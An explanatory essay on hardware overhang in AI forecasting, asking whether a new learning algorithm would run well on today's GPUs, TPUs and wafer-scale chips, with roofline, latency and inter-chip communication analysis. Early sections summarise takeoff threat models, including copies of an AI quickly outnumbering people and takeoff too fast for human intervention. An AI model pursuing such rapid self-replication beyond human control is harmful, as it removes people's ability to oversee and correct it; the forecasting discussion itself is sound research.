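# Would a new AI algorithm make today's AI chips obsolete? Hardware overhang and the persistence of specialised chips

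## What is a hardware overhang, and why does it depend on the kind of chip?

In AI forecasting, a hardware overhang exists when enough machines to run many powerful AI systems are installed before anyone has written the software. Once the software exists, its owners can soon run many copies of it on those machines. Without an overhang, the first powerful system is expensive and stays rare until factories produce more chips. Forecasters care about the difference because it affects how much time people would have to react.

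*Hardware overhang*, a short page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" when developers finish the software. The definition includes hardware that people could divert to AI from other work, so a chip counts only if the new software can run on it.

The researchers Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman presented the idea of a hardware overhang in an October 2010 conference talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will run on roughly the largest computer its builders can afford. Little computing power will be left for copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving for years after it is powerful enough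 for human-level AI. When someone finds the missing idea, there will already be enough hardware to run many copies, or faster and bigger versions. Sandberg concluded that pessimists about software should expect a late and very sharp transition, and doubted that anyone could argue coherently for a late and smooth one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a wider audience in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as part of a discussion of takeoff: the passage from AI at about the human level to AI far above it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists Bostrom's categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom modelled the speed as a ratio:

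rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Buying more computers is an easy improvement, so it lowers recalcitrance. With an overhang, the computers already exist, so there is no wait for delivery. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) calls this prospect a "computing overhang" and describes copies of an AI quickly outnumbering people. The idea had entered formal risk analysis by 2016. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists three routes to a takeoff too fast for human intervention: abundant hardware, an AI that rapidly develops faster hardware, and an AI that rapidly develops smarter software.

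### Three meanings of one term

Many later writers have extended "overhang" to mean the possibility of suddenly scaling up training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. In 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, defined it as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, mainly by using more computing power in training. This meaning is used in the debate about pausing AI. If governments banned large training runs for five years while chips kept improving, labs might advance suddenly as soon as the ban ended.

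In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technical progress. Only one, the land speed record, showed faster growth after an outside interruption. The record stalled when war began in 1939 and jumped in the two years after 1963, when drivers first used jet engines. Engineers had developed these engines for aircraft in the meantime. Heninger took this as a reason not to treat a leap after a pause as the default forecast.

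Hardware overhang can also mean the spare capacity created when a better algorithm lets existing chips do far more than before. Improvements in algorithms can be very large. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported in 2010 that computers solved a benchmark production planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

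*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the term more loosely, for any abundance of cheap, powerful hardware for AI. The risk it describes is that small teams with little money could build a superintelligence.

*Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post, recommends that people avoid the term or define it every time they use it. Its author had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and received several different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this definition is useless unless the algorithms are specified, because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. If the term had to have one official meaning, the post favours the one about scaling up training runs.

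How much the kind of chip matters depends on which meaning is used. A lab that resumes larger training runs after a pause would probably use much the same methods as before, on chips its engineers chose for those methods. But when the question is how many copies of a new system could run, the software may be of a new kind and may not suit existing chips. Below, "hardware overhang" always has this second meaning, which follows the AI Impacts definition.

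### Would the hardware be sitting there?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 forum post, objects that developers of any promising AI would already be working near the limit of the hardware they could get. An overhang could build up only if they passed up profits for years. One participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book similarly found it surprising that a cheap and helpful resource would still be unused when AI reached the human level.

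The objection is weaker than it looks, because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and that a copy could run on about eight. If so, the chips that trained the model could run 1,250 copies of it as soon as training ended, even if no chip had ever been idle. These figures are guesses, but the point would hold even if the real gap were far smaller.

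Another answer, also raised in the reading group, is that the right algorithm might differ so much from its predecessors that nobody could have used the spare hardware for it earlier. This may be so, but the more the new algorithm differs from the old ones, the less reason we have to expect chips bought for the old ones to run it well.

### From flexible chips to specialised ones

The forecasts that Sandberg discussed in 2010 were about CPUs, which lose little performance when the algorithm changes. A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor in every laptop and server. It has a modest number of powerful cores, each of which can follow its own program, switch to different instructions depending on a result, and handle data scattered around memory. A CPU can therefore run almost any software tolerably well, but much of its silicon goes into managing instructions, which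 leaves less for arithmetic.

CPUs also stopped improving at their old pace. Their speed on a single stream of instructions grew by 52% a year in the 1980s but by only 3% a year in 2018, according to a lecture that year by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, cited in Jacob Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. Hennessy and Patterson expected designers to turn to accelerators, chips that do one family of calculations much faster than a CPU can.

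For AI, that family is matrix multiplication. A neural network stores what it has learned as large grids of numbers. To process a piece of text or an image, the computer turns it into numbers, multiplies them by one grid after another and adds up the products, with some simpler operations in between. Peake estimates that training a leading model takes about 10<sup>25</sup> of these multiply-and-add steps. Most can run at the same time, since one product rarely depends on another.

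The GPU (graphics processing unit) happened to suit such work. Engineers first designed it to draw images, which means doing the same small calculation for millions of points on a screen. So a GPU runs thousands of simple threads at once, in groups that apply one instruction to many pieces of data, while a CPU assigns the work. In 2006 Nvidia released the first GPU that supported CUDA, its system for programming GPUs to do general calculations. A modern GPU can train a language model, render graphics or simulate the weather. It performs poorly when each thread needs to follow different instructions, or when there is only enough work for one thread.

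Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have also contained matrix units, which the company calls tensor cores. A matrix unit can only multiply blocks of numbers and add the results. A modern GPU's programmable cores can run any calculation that splits into many similar pieces, but most of its advertised AI speed comes from the matrix units, which are no use to an algorithm without matrix multiplication.

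Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is even more specialised for matrix arithmetic. Its central component is a large grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip doesn't have to access memory at each step. According to Peake, the first TPU did 29 times as much neural-network work as a CPU and was 80 times as energy-efficient. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and programmers can write new software for them. But calculations that programmers cannot turn into matrix arithmetic have to run on smaller, much slower parts of the chip. Amazon's Trainium chips use a similar grid design.

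Fixed-function chips are the most specialised. Their circuits carry out one task or one model design and can't be reprogrammed for another. A Bitcoin-mining chip, for example, computes only one mathematical function. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) explores hardware that would embody a single neural network, perhaps with 10<sup>15</sup> or even 10<sup>18</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers in the grids). According to the paper, nobody would adopt hardware for models that large unless training them were also feasible. If the algorithm changed, such a chip could run only the old model.

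From CPUs through GPUs and TPUs to fixed-function chips, each step increases speed and saves electricity but narrows the range of programs that run well. Nearly all the computing power that AI companies have installed is in the middle, in GPUs and TPU-like chips. New software could clearly use that computing power if it were all in CPUs, and clearly couldn't if it were all in fixed-function chips, but the answer is less obvious for the chips these companies have.

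These companies buy memory along with the processors. An accelerator needs a constant supply of numbers, and most accelerators get it from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips right next to the processor, linked to it by a very wide connection. Each GPU in Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation of 2025 has 288 gigabytes of it, and Peake lists a terabyte for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. Whether an algorithm benefits from such memory depends on how it reads its data.

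Large customers mostly buy accelerators by the rack. An AI rack is a cabinet of accelerators, CPUs, memory, network links and cooling, sold and run as one machine. Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB300 NVL72, for example, holds 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and switches that let any GPU exchange data quickly with any other. The Rubin Ultra racks on Peake's list draw 600 kilowatts each. The CPUs in a rack are general-purpose processors, but they mainly keep the accelerators supplied with work and do only a tiny share of the arithmetic.

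### The premise about fit

The argument for a hardware overhang therefore requires that the chips already installed suit the new software, a premise that early versions of the argument could leave unstated. Bostrom treated computing power as proportional to spending, so that twice the funding buys twice the computers and runs twice as many copies of the software. *Superintelligence* mentions that extra processors speed up a single program only to the extent that the program can be split into parts that run in parallel, but it does not discuss whether the processors might be of the wrong kind.

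In 2025 a reader asked Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, whether GPUs would remain useful after a change of algorithm, or whether an architecture far enough from deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would need a new type of hardware. The reader added that a poor fit with existing chips might hardly matter if the new algorithm were efficient enough. Byrnes expects a new kind of algorithm, very different from today's language models, to arrive when a large stock of chips is already in place. His earlier *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* discusses the opinion that inventing the algorithms for human-level AI sooner would be safer because it would leave a smaller overhang.

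Byrnes replied that GPUs would probably not be the best chip for the next paradigm but would work well enough after some software work. He expected researchers to do that work early, while the new approach still looked unimportant to everyone else. Another participant agreed that programmers could translate almost any design into a form that runs efficiently on GPUs or TPUs, but thought that a bad starting point might delay them by years. Both offered informed expectations without measurements.

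One argument that a new algorithm would leave accelerators useless is that neural networks succeeded partly because they suited the available chips. Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the hardware and software of their day, whether or not they are better than the alternatives. On this view, current AI and current chips fit each other well because researchers kept the ideas that ran fast on GPUs, and Nvidia and Google then built chips to run those ideas faster. A method developed outside this loop might not use matrix multiplication at all. It could be a long chain of small steps, each waiting for the one before, or it could jump unpredictably around a huge memory. Hooker allows that a breakthrough may need "an entirely different combination of algorithm, hardware and software". In that case the matrix units would sit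 idle, the rest of each chip would run the algorithm poorly, and there would be no usable overhang until someone manufactured different hardware. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* contains an early form of this worry, that the key algorithms might not split into parallel parts and that finding versions that do could itself be slow work.

The counterargument is that GPUs are flexible. They were designed for graphics, later proved useful for neural networks, and already run plenty of other algorithms. Even if an AI built on a new method ran at a tenth of the speed that the hardware allows, a large enough installed base could still run a great many copies of it. Hooker's lottery can also support this view. Researchers try out ideas on the machines they have, so the next idea to succeed will probably be one that already runs passably on a GPU.

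Accelerators might also stay in use for a commercial reason. The old models would still work after a new algorithm appeared, and a company that has already paid for its racks needs only enough income to cover electricity and upkeep. It could keep the racks running as long as customers wanted the old models. That would protect the owners' investment but add little to the overhang, because a rack that can run only the old models can't run copies of the new system.

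## What makes an algorithm run fast or slowly on a given chip?

An algorithm's speed on an accelerator depends on four limits: how many calculations the chip can do each second, how many bytes it can read from memory each second, how long it waits for any one piece of data, and how quickly it can exchange results with other chips. The tightest limit determines the speed, so raising the others helps little. Manufacturers usually advertise arithmetic speed, which is often not the tightest limit.

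### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

A chip's arithmetic speed depends heavily on the kind of calculation. Nvidia rates the matrix units of its current Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers and 17,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. It rates the programmable cores at 130 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A program that does a lot of calculation but no matrix multiplication would therefore run at about a thirtieth of the 16-bit matrix speed.

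Nvidia seems to have accepted this gap on purpose. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200*, a test of the previous generation, notes that older Nvidia GPUs could do 16-bit arithmetic in their programmable cores at twice the 32-bit rate, but the B200 can't. The tester guesses that Nvidia decided to leave 16-bit work to the matrix units.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second. For the Rubin GPU it is 19.2 trillion, or 19.2 terabytes. In that second, the GPU's matrix units can do 4,000 trillion calculations on 16-bit numbers, or about 208 for each byte read. If a program does fewer than 208 calculations on each byte it reads, the matrix units are idle part of the time.

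The number of calculations an algorithm does for each byte it reads is its arithmetic intensity. Williams, Waterman and Patterson turned the comparison into a formula in 2009, known as the roofline rule:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Attainable speed rises with arithmetic intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. Akash Network, a marketplace for cloud computing, lists the intensity at which speed levels off for four earlier Nvidia GPUs doing 16-bit arithmetic: 153 calculations per byte for the A100, 295 for the H100, 206 for the H200 and 281 for the B200. Rubin's 208 falls within that range. An algorithm that does 300 or more calculations per byte can therefore keep the matrix units of all five chips busy.

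Multiplying large matrices requires many calculations for each byte of data moved. Suppose two grids of 16-bit numbers each have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Each of the 100 million entries in their product requires 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about two trillion calculations. The chip has to read two grids and write one, which is 600 megabytes if it moves each number only once, so it does about 3,300 calculations per byte. On a Rubin GPU, the arithmetic takes half a millisecond and the memory traffic only 0.03 milliseconds. Doubling the sides of the grids doubles the number of calculations per byte, because there are eight times as many calculations but only four times as much data.

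Writing text for one user is at the other extreme. A language model produces its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce one token with a model of 70 billion 16-bit parameters, the chip reads all 140 gigabytes of them and uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition. That is one calculation per byte, so the roofline rule limits the chip to 19.2 trillion calculations a second, less than half a percent of its peak. Reading the parameters takes 7.3 milliseconds and the arithmetic only 0.035 milliseconds, so the chip can produce at most about 137 tokens a second. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of technical notes, applies the same method to a model a tenth of the size on an H100. Reading that model's 14 gigabytes takes at least 4.2 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to 238 tokens a second.

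An algorithm's efficiency penalty is the factor by which it runs slower than the chip's rated speed would allow. When the model serves one user on a Rubin GPU, the penalty is about 208, even though the model consists almost entirely of the matrix arithmetic that Nvidia designed the chip for.

By the same rule, some algorithms would run just as fast without the matrix units. Rubin's programmable cores can do about seven calculations in the time it takes to read a byte (130 divided by 19.2). If an algorithm does fewer than seven per byte, those cores can keep up with the memory, and matrix units wouldn't make it faster. A new method without matrix multiplication would have the full thirtyfold slowdown only if it also did hundreds of calculations per byte.

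Changing a program's arithmetic intensity can also change which chip runs it best. When Chips and Cheese tested FluidX3D, a program that simulates fluids, the B200 beat AMD's MI300X because it has faster memory. The tester then stored the numbers in a compact format, which reduced memory traffic but required extra arithmetic to decode, and a related AMD chip, the MI300A, overtook the B200.

A chip's rated bandwidth applies when a program reads neighbouring data in order from the memory right beside the processor. Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*, measured how speed falls when some or all of the data is stored elsewhere. They tested Nvidia's GB200, a module that joins Blackwell GPUs to a CPU and lets programmers treat the memory of both as one pool. A simple test that read data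 in order reached 3,963 gigabytes a second from the GPU's own memory but only 304 from the CPU's. When the data exceeded the GPU's memory by a quarter, the system had to keep swapping it in and out, and speeds fell from over 4,600 gigabytes a second to roughly 1,000.

Graddon and colleagues also found that scattered reads waste bandwidth, because chips fetch memory in blocks. If a GPU fetches 32 bytes and the program needs only four of them, seven-eighths of the traffic is useless.

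### Memory latency

Memory latency is the time between a chip's request for a piece of data and the data's arrival. Engineers measure it with a test called a pointer chase. They fill the memory with a randomly ordered chain, in which each location holds the address of the next, and time how long a program takes to follow it. The program can't skip ahead, because it gets each address only by finishing the previous read.

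*Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) uses this test to map the memory of two Nvidia GPUs. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that a read from main memory took between 566 and 656 clock cycles on three others. That was about twice as long as a read from each chip's larger cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU, 600 cycles take 400 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

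Chips and Cheese found that main memory has somewhat higher latency on the newer B200 GPU than on the H100 or the A100, although the B200 has nearly four times the A100's memory bandwidth.

A server CPU typically waits around 100 nanoseconds for main memory. The difference between a CPU and the B200 is greater in the fastest cache, where a CPU needs about one nanosecond and the B200 needed 19.6 in the Chips and Cheese test.

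A serial algorithm, whose steps must run in order because each needs the result of the one before, can run faster on an ordinary CPU than on the most powerful GPU. If each step depends on data read from memory in the step before, the chip must wait for one read to finish before it starts the next. At 400 nanoseconds a read, a GPU can take only 2.5 million steps a second, however many cores it has. If each step reads eight bytes, that is 20 megabytes a second, about a millionth of the Rubin GPU's rated bandwidth. Adding a second GPU would not help, because it would have no work until the first had finished. A CPU, at 100 nanoseconds a read, would take 10 million steps a second, and many more if the data fitted into its caches.

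GPUs reach their rated bandwidth by waiting for a huge number of reads at the same time. Little's law, a result from the theory of queues, gives the amount:

data in flight = bandwidth × latency

By the same law, if ten customers enter a shop each minute and each stays for five minutes, the shop has 50 customers inside on average. The B200 has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. With a latency of 400 nanoseconds, 3.2 million bytes must be on their way to the processor at any moment to use all of that bandwidth. That is 800,000 four-byte numbers, and the program has to request all of them before it knows the value of any.

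This explains why GPUs run so many threads. The B200 has 148 cores, each of which can hold up to 2,048 threads, or about 300,000 in total. To keep the memory fully busy, every thread must have two or three reads under way. When one group of threads is waiting for data, the core switches to another that is ready, so it loses no time as long as some group always has work. A CPU with a bandwidth of half a terabyte a second and a latency of 100 nanoseconds needs only 50,000 bytes in flight, a sixty-fourth as much as the B200. CPU designers use the silicon this saves to shorten the waits, with large caches and circuits that predict which data the program will need next.

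Independent work can also come from running many copies of the same program. A GPU that runs one serial program slowly might still run thousands of copies at once, provided each copy needs little memory of its own. The number of copies could matter more for a hardware overhang than the speed of each one.

### Communication between chips

Many models are too big for one chip or run too slowly on it, so their owners divide them among several. The chips then have to exchange results over links that are slower than memory. A Rubin GPU reads its own memory at 19.2 terabytes a second, but it exchanges data with other GPUs in its rack at 3 terabytes a second and with the network outside the rack at 0.45. The rate falls six- or sevenfold at each step.

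Delays grow with distance too. Chips and Cheese found that two cores on a B200 took 90 to 100 nanoseconds to pass a value between them in good cases and 190 to 220 in bad ones, probably when the value had to cross between the chip's two pieces of silicon. The delay between machines is much longer. Cerebras advertises a delay "as low as two microseconds" between two of its dinner-plate-sized chips in its CS-4 system, according to the AI Infra Summit (2026), which is about ten times the worst delay inside the B200.

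Amdahl's law shows why adding chips eventually stops helping. If a share *p* of the work divides perfectly among *n* chips and the rest does not divide at all, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If 99% of the work can be split across chips, 72 chips run it 42 times as fast as one chip, and 1,000 chips run it 91 times as fast. The speed-up can never exceed 100 times, because the remaining 1% takes the same time however many chips are used.

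Communication between chips limits speed in the same way as that remaining 1%. Suppose the model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, with two exchanges between chips per layer and five microseconds per exchange, which are plausible round numbers. One Rubin GPU needs 7.3 milliseconds per token. Eight GPUs reduce the reading time to 0.9 milliseconds, but the 160 exchanges add 0.8, for a total of 1.7. With 72 GPUs, reading takes only 0.1 milliseconds but the exchanges still take 0.8, so nine times as many chips give slightly less than double the speed.

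Real machines also run slower than their memory bandwidth would allow. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, considers a server with eight B200 GPUs running GLM-5, a large open model, for one user. The server must read about 21 gigabytes of parameters to produce each token, and its eight chips together read 64 terabytes a second, so bandwidth alone would allow 3,047 tokens a second. In practice GPUs "come nowhere close". SemiAnalysis attributes this to delays, since a GPU produces each token by running many small programs one after another and loses time whenever it starts one or waits for all its parts to finish.

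Software can keep a chip from running as fast as its hardware allows. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) describes tests of Nvidia's B200 and its successor, the B300, at a research computing centre. The B300 has more memory, yet it was slower on convolutional networks, a type often used for images. Two servers with identical chips gave different results when they ran different builds of the same program, so some of the apparent differences between chips came from software alone. The paper emphasises the maturity of the manufacturer's software at the time of purchase more than any other influence on real speed. A new algorithm would start with no tuned software, so its first measured speed on a GPU would probably understate what the chip could do.

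### Bringing memory and processors closer together

Designers have responded to these limits by shortening the distance data travels. An early step was to place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. AI racks apply the same idea to groups of chips. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, 72 GPUs exchange data at a combined 216 terabytes a second, so a model too large for one GPU can run across dozens of them without using the much slower network outside the rack.

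Racks help most when users want fast answers. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* compares the GB300 rack with older H100s. The rack had 20 times the throughput when each user received 40 tokens a second, and 100 times at 120 tokens a second. Newer chips account for some of this gain, but the wider gap at the higher speed fits what Amdahl's law predicts for machines with slow links.

Google has concentrated on reducing the number of links a message between chips must cross. Huxiu's *GPU帝国松动* (2026), a Chinese survey of new AI chips, describes the TPU 8i, a version of Google's chip for running models. In a group of 1,024 of these chips, a message between any two must cross at most seven links, compared with 16 in the previous layout. The chip also has a circuit that speeds up the step in which many chips combine their results.

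Other designs put the working memory on the processor chip itself. This memory, called SRAM, is much faster than high-bandwidth memory but takes up far more silicon per byte. Nvidia sells one such chip, the Groq 3 LPU. It has 500 megabytes of SRAM, which it can read at 150 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia. A Rubin GPU has 576 times as much memory but about an eighth of the bandwidth.

The LPU also handles latency differently from a GPU. Its compiler, the software that translates a program into the chip's instructions, decides in advance when each number will move and when each calculation will start. The chip has no caches and doesn't rely on switching between thousands of threads. The hardware keeps hundreds of chips in step so data arrives on schedule. The compiler can set this schedule because a language model does largely the same operations in the same order for every token. It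 could plan much less in advance if an algorithm chose its next read based on its last result.

Cerebras goes further and makes a single processor from almost a whole wafer, the round slice of silicon that chip factories normally cut into many processors. According to Huxiu, its WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimetres and has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which the cores read at a combined 21,000 terabytes a second. Data that would travel between GPUs over cables and switches crosses a continuous piece of silicon instead.

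Dividing a machine's memory capacity by its memory bandwidth gives the time it needs to read its entire memory once. If a model fills the memory and uses all its parameters for every token, this is the shortest possible time per token. The figures for the GB300 rack are from Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026), and the times follow from the published specifications.

| Machine | Memory for the model | Bandwidth | Time to read it all once |
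|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 milliseconds |
| Nvidia GB300 rack, 72 GPUs | 20,000 GB | 576 TB/s | 35 milliseconds |
| Groq 3 LPX rack, 256 chips | 128 GB | 40,000 TB/s | 0.003 milliseconds |
| Cerebras CS-3, one wafer | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 milliseconds |

The machines with on-chip memory are thousands of times faster by this measure, but they hold very little data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. It would fit in two Rubin GPUs, or in about 1,000 Groq chips spread over four racks. The machines with on-chip memory would suit a new algorithm that read a small amount of data repeatedly, but would be a poor choice for one that needed a huge memory and used each part of it rarely.

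### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model answers a request in two stages, which run into different limits. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together, and each step multiplies two large grids of numbers. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all those before it. Each step therefore multiplies a large grid by a single column of numbers. Peake puts the resulting drop in arithmetic intensity at several orders of magnitude.

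According to Akash Network, if a chip processes *B* tokens together and stores each parameter in *b* bytes, the arithmetic intensity is 2*B*/*b* calculations per byte. With 16-bit numbers, *b* is two, so the intensity equals the number of tokens. Arithmetic speed is therefore the limit when the chip processes a 2,000-token prompt, at 2,000 calculations per byte, while memory is the limit when it generates one user's next token, at one calculation per byte.

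Operators narrow the gap by batching, which means generating text for many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every user in the batch. By the formula, a Rubin GPU would need a batch of about 208 users to keep its 16-bit matrix units busy.

Two things limit the gains from batching. A larger batch usually slows each user's answer. The model also keeps intermediate results for every conversation, called the KV cache, which the chip has to read again for each new token. Users can share the parameters but not the cache, so as conversations get longer, the chip uses more of its bandwidth to read data that serves only one user.

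SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* shows the memory limit in practice by comparing two generations of Nvidia GPU on the same model with the same 8-bit numbers. The B200 has 2.27 times the arithmetic speed of the H200 and 1.67 times the memory bandwidth, and costs 1.38 times as much per hour. If arithmetic were the limit, the B200 should produce 1.64 times as many tokens per dollar, and if memory were the limit, 1.21 times as many. At 80 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 1.22 times as many, so most of the B200's extra arithmetic speed went unused.

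Programmers can also make the writing stage less serial. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens while reading its parameters only once. This turns part of a serial job into parallel work, which GPUs do well, without changing the hardware.

Until recently, operators mostly ran both stages on the same GPUs. In 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip mainly for reading. It was designed to do up to 30,000 trillion calculations a second on 4-bit numbers and to have 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, a cheaper type of memory. This suited reading, which needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little bandwidth. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported in March that the chip was no longer in the company's plans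 and that Groq chips, which specialise in writing, seemed to have replaced it. ServeTheHome noted that Nvidia had never officially cancelled it.

Nvidia's change of plan fits the way people now use models. Systems that reason at length or work as agents generate many more tokens per request, often in long chains where each step can't start until the previous one finishes, so small delays add up. The Groq racks entered full production in August 2026. Nvidia reported that they produced 3,400 tokens a second on a model with 31 billion parameters and prompts of 100,000 tokens.

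GPUs and Groq chips can share the work in more than one way. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX Accelerates Agentic Inference* describes a simple version in which the GPUs process the prompt and send the KV cache once to the Groq chips, which generate the output. In another version, the GPUs keep the cache and do the calculations that involve it, while the Groq chips do the rest of each layer from their on-chip memory. This version needs fast links between the chips because they exchange data for every token.

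Other companies made similar pairings in 2026. In March Amazon (2026) announced a service in which its Trainium chips read prompts and Cerebras machines write answers. Intel and the chip designer SambaNova followed in April with a design that, according to ABI Research, can use SambaNova's chips for the writing stage alone. AMD (2026) announced a combination of its racks with Cerebras machines in July, and Nvidia did the same with its GB300 racks on 1 December.

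Cerebras has published a result from one such system in commercial use. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that moving prompt reading from the company's CS-3 machines to AMD GPUs gave five times the throughput per megawatt of CS-3 machines doing both jobs, with no loss of writing speed. This is good evidence that wafers read prompts inefficiently, but it doesn't show how the pairing compares with GPUs alone.

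In these systems, GPUs still handle the reading stage but now only part of the writing stage. According to Nvidia's announcement with Cerebras, operators can move GPUs between prompt reading and other work as demand changes.

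## Which kinds of new learning algorithm would favour other hardware?

A new learning algorithm would favour different hardware if it relied on something GPUs handle badly, such as a long chain of dependent steps, scattered memory reads or a very large memory. Some proposed methods fit this description, but others would run on GPUs about as well as current models do.

### More search and sampling

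In a search, a model writes many full or partial answers, a scoring method picks the promising ones, and the model continues from those. Developers can then train the next model on the best results. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in roughly this way. In 2024 many people in AI discussed whether training language models would soon consist mostly of search.

In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* (2024), the essayist Gwern Branwen concluded that a shift towards search would be "not too bad" for the value of GPU data centres. Search is easy to split up because its branches can run separately until their results are compared. A company could spread the work over many data centres, or even over volunteers' home computers, as the developers of the game-playing programs Leela Zero and Stockfish do. It might regret paying perhaps 20% extra to put all its GPUs on one site, but the GPUs would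 still be useful.

GPUs handle this kind of work well, because they can batch branches just as they batch users' requests. About 208 branches would keep a Rubin GPU's 16-bit matrix units busy. The GPUs can also be far apart, because sending a branch takes much less time than writing it. A model with 70 billion parameters needs at least 15 seconds to write a 2,000-token branch on one Rubin GPU, and the resulting few kilobytes of text can reach another continent in about a tenth of a second.

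Search is harder to spread across chips when it runs in many short rounds, each depending on the results of the last. Adding chips then allows more branches per round but doesn't shorten the rounds.

Gwern points out that a model that relies on search could become much more intelligent as soon as someone gave it more computing power. The owner of a large data centre could therefore use spare chips to run either many ordinary copies or a few much cleverer ones. Small competitors could also pool their GPUs, so the new system could use hardware outside the biggest sites.

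### Highly serial training

Training can use so many chips today because models learn from large batches of examples, and the work on each batch can be divided among the chips. The chips calculate how each of thousands of examples should change the parameters, then combine the results into a single update. Training a large language model takes hundreds of thousands of these updates, made one after another.

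Gwern describes several ways in which this could change:

- A new rule for correcting the parameters might learn from far fewer examples, or reach a better final result, but be hard to divide among machines.
- Recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward, might return in a form that developers can't train in parallel.
- The best results might come from millions or billions of tiny steps, perhaps with a single example in each.
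- Choosing the ideal next example might matter more than the number of examples. A large batch would then be wasteful, because the developer would have to choose most of it before knowing what the model had just learned.

Gwern's general reason for taking this seriously is that most important problems in scientific computing are highly serial, so the field neglected GPUs for a long time. Deep learning is an exception, but it might not remain one.

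A serial training run might occupy a few dozen GPUs, or a hundred. Adding more would slow it down, because each step would have to wait for messages to cross a larger network. The rest of a data centre with a million GPUs could run old models but couldn't help train the new one.

Gwern thinks the model would probably still be a neural network, so CPUs would not be the natural replacement. The ideal machine would be a single chip that completes one training step as fast as possible. The closest existing product is the wafer-sized processor from Cerebras. Gwern cites the company's own example from scientific computing, in which an early Cerebras machine took 28 microseconds for each step of solving a set of equations, while a cluster of CPUs took about 2,000. Gwern says the Cerebras machine was over 200 times faster, but these figures give a speedup of about 70 times.

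Faster steps would matter a great deal, because the duration of a serial run is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. Suppose the leading company's chip completes a step in 1 millisecond and the best GPU takes 50. The leader would complete about 16 billion steps in half a year, while a competitor with GPUs would need 25 years for the same run. Competitors would have to obtain fast serial chips of their own, waste enormous computing power trying to divide the work, or ask the leader for permission to run its model in their data centres.

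Gwern put the probability of this scenario below 25% and thought that large GPU data centres, perhaps combined with search, were more likely to lead to human-level AI. Gwern still considered the probability high enough for companies spending $100 billion on hardware to hedge against it.

The step times are illustrative, and the advantage would probably be smaller for large models. A Cerebras CS-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory on its wafer. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its latest correction and running averages of earlier ones, so one wafer can hold a model of fewer than three billion parameters during training. A larger model would need several wafers or have to bring in data from outside the wafer, and both add delays.

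Although serial training would leave GPUs idle, Gwern expects that companies could still run the finished model in their GPU data centres. If so, the leader would need special chips to train the model but could run a million copies of it on existing GPUs, so some of the hardware overhang would remain.

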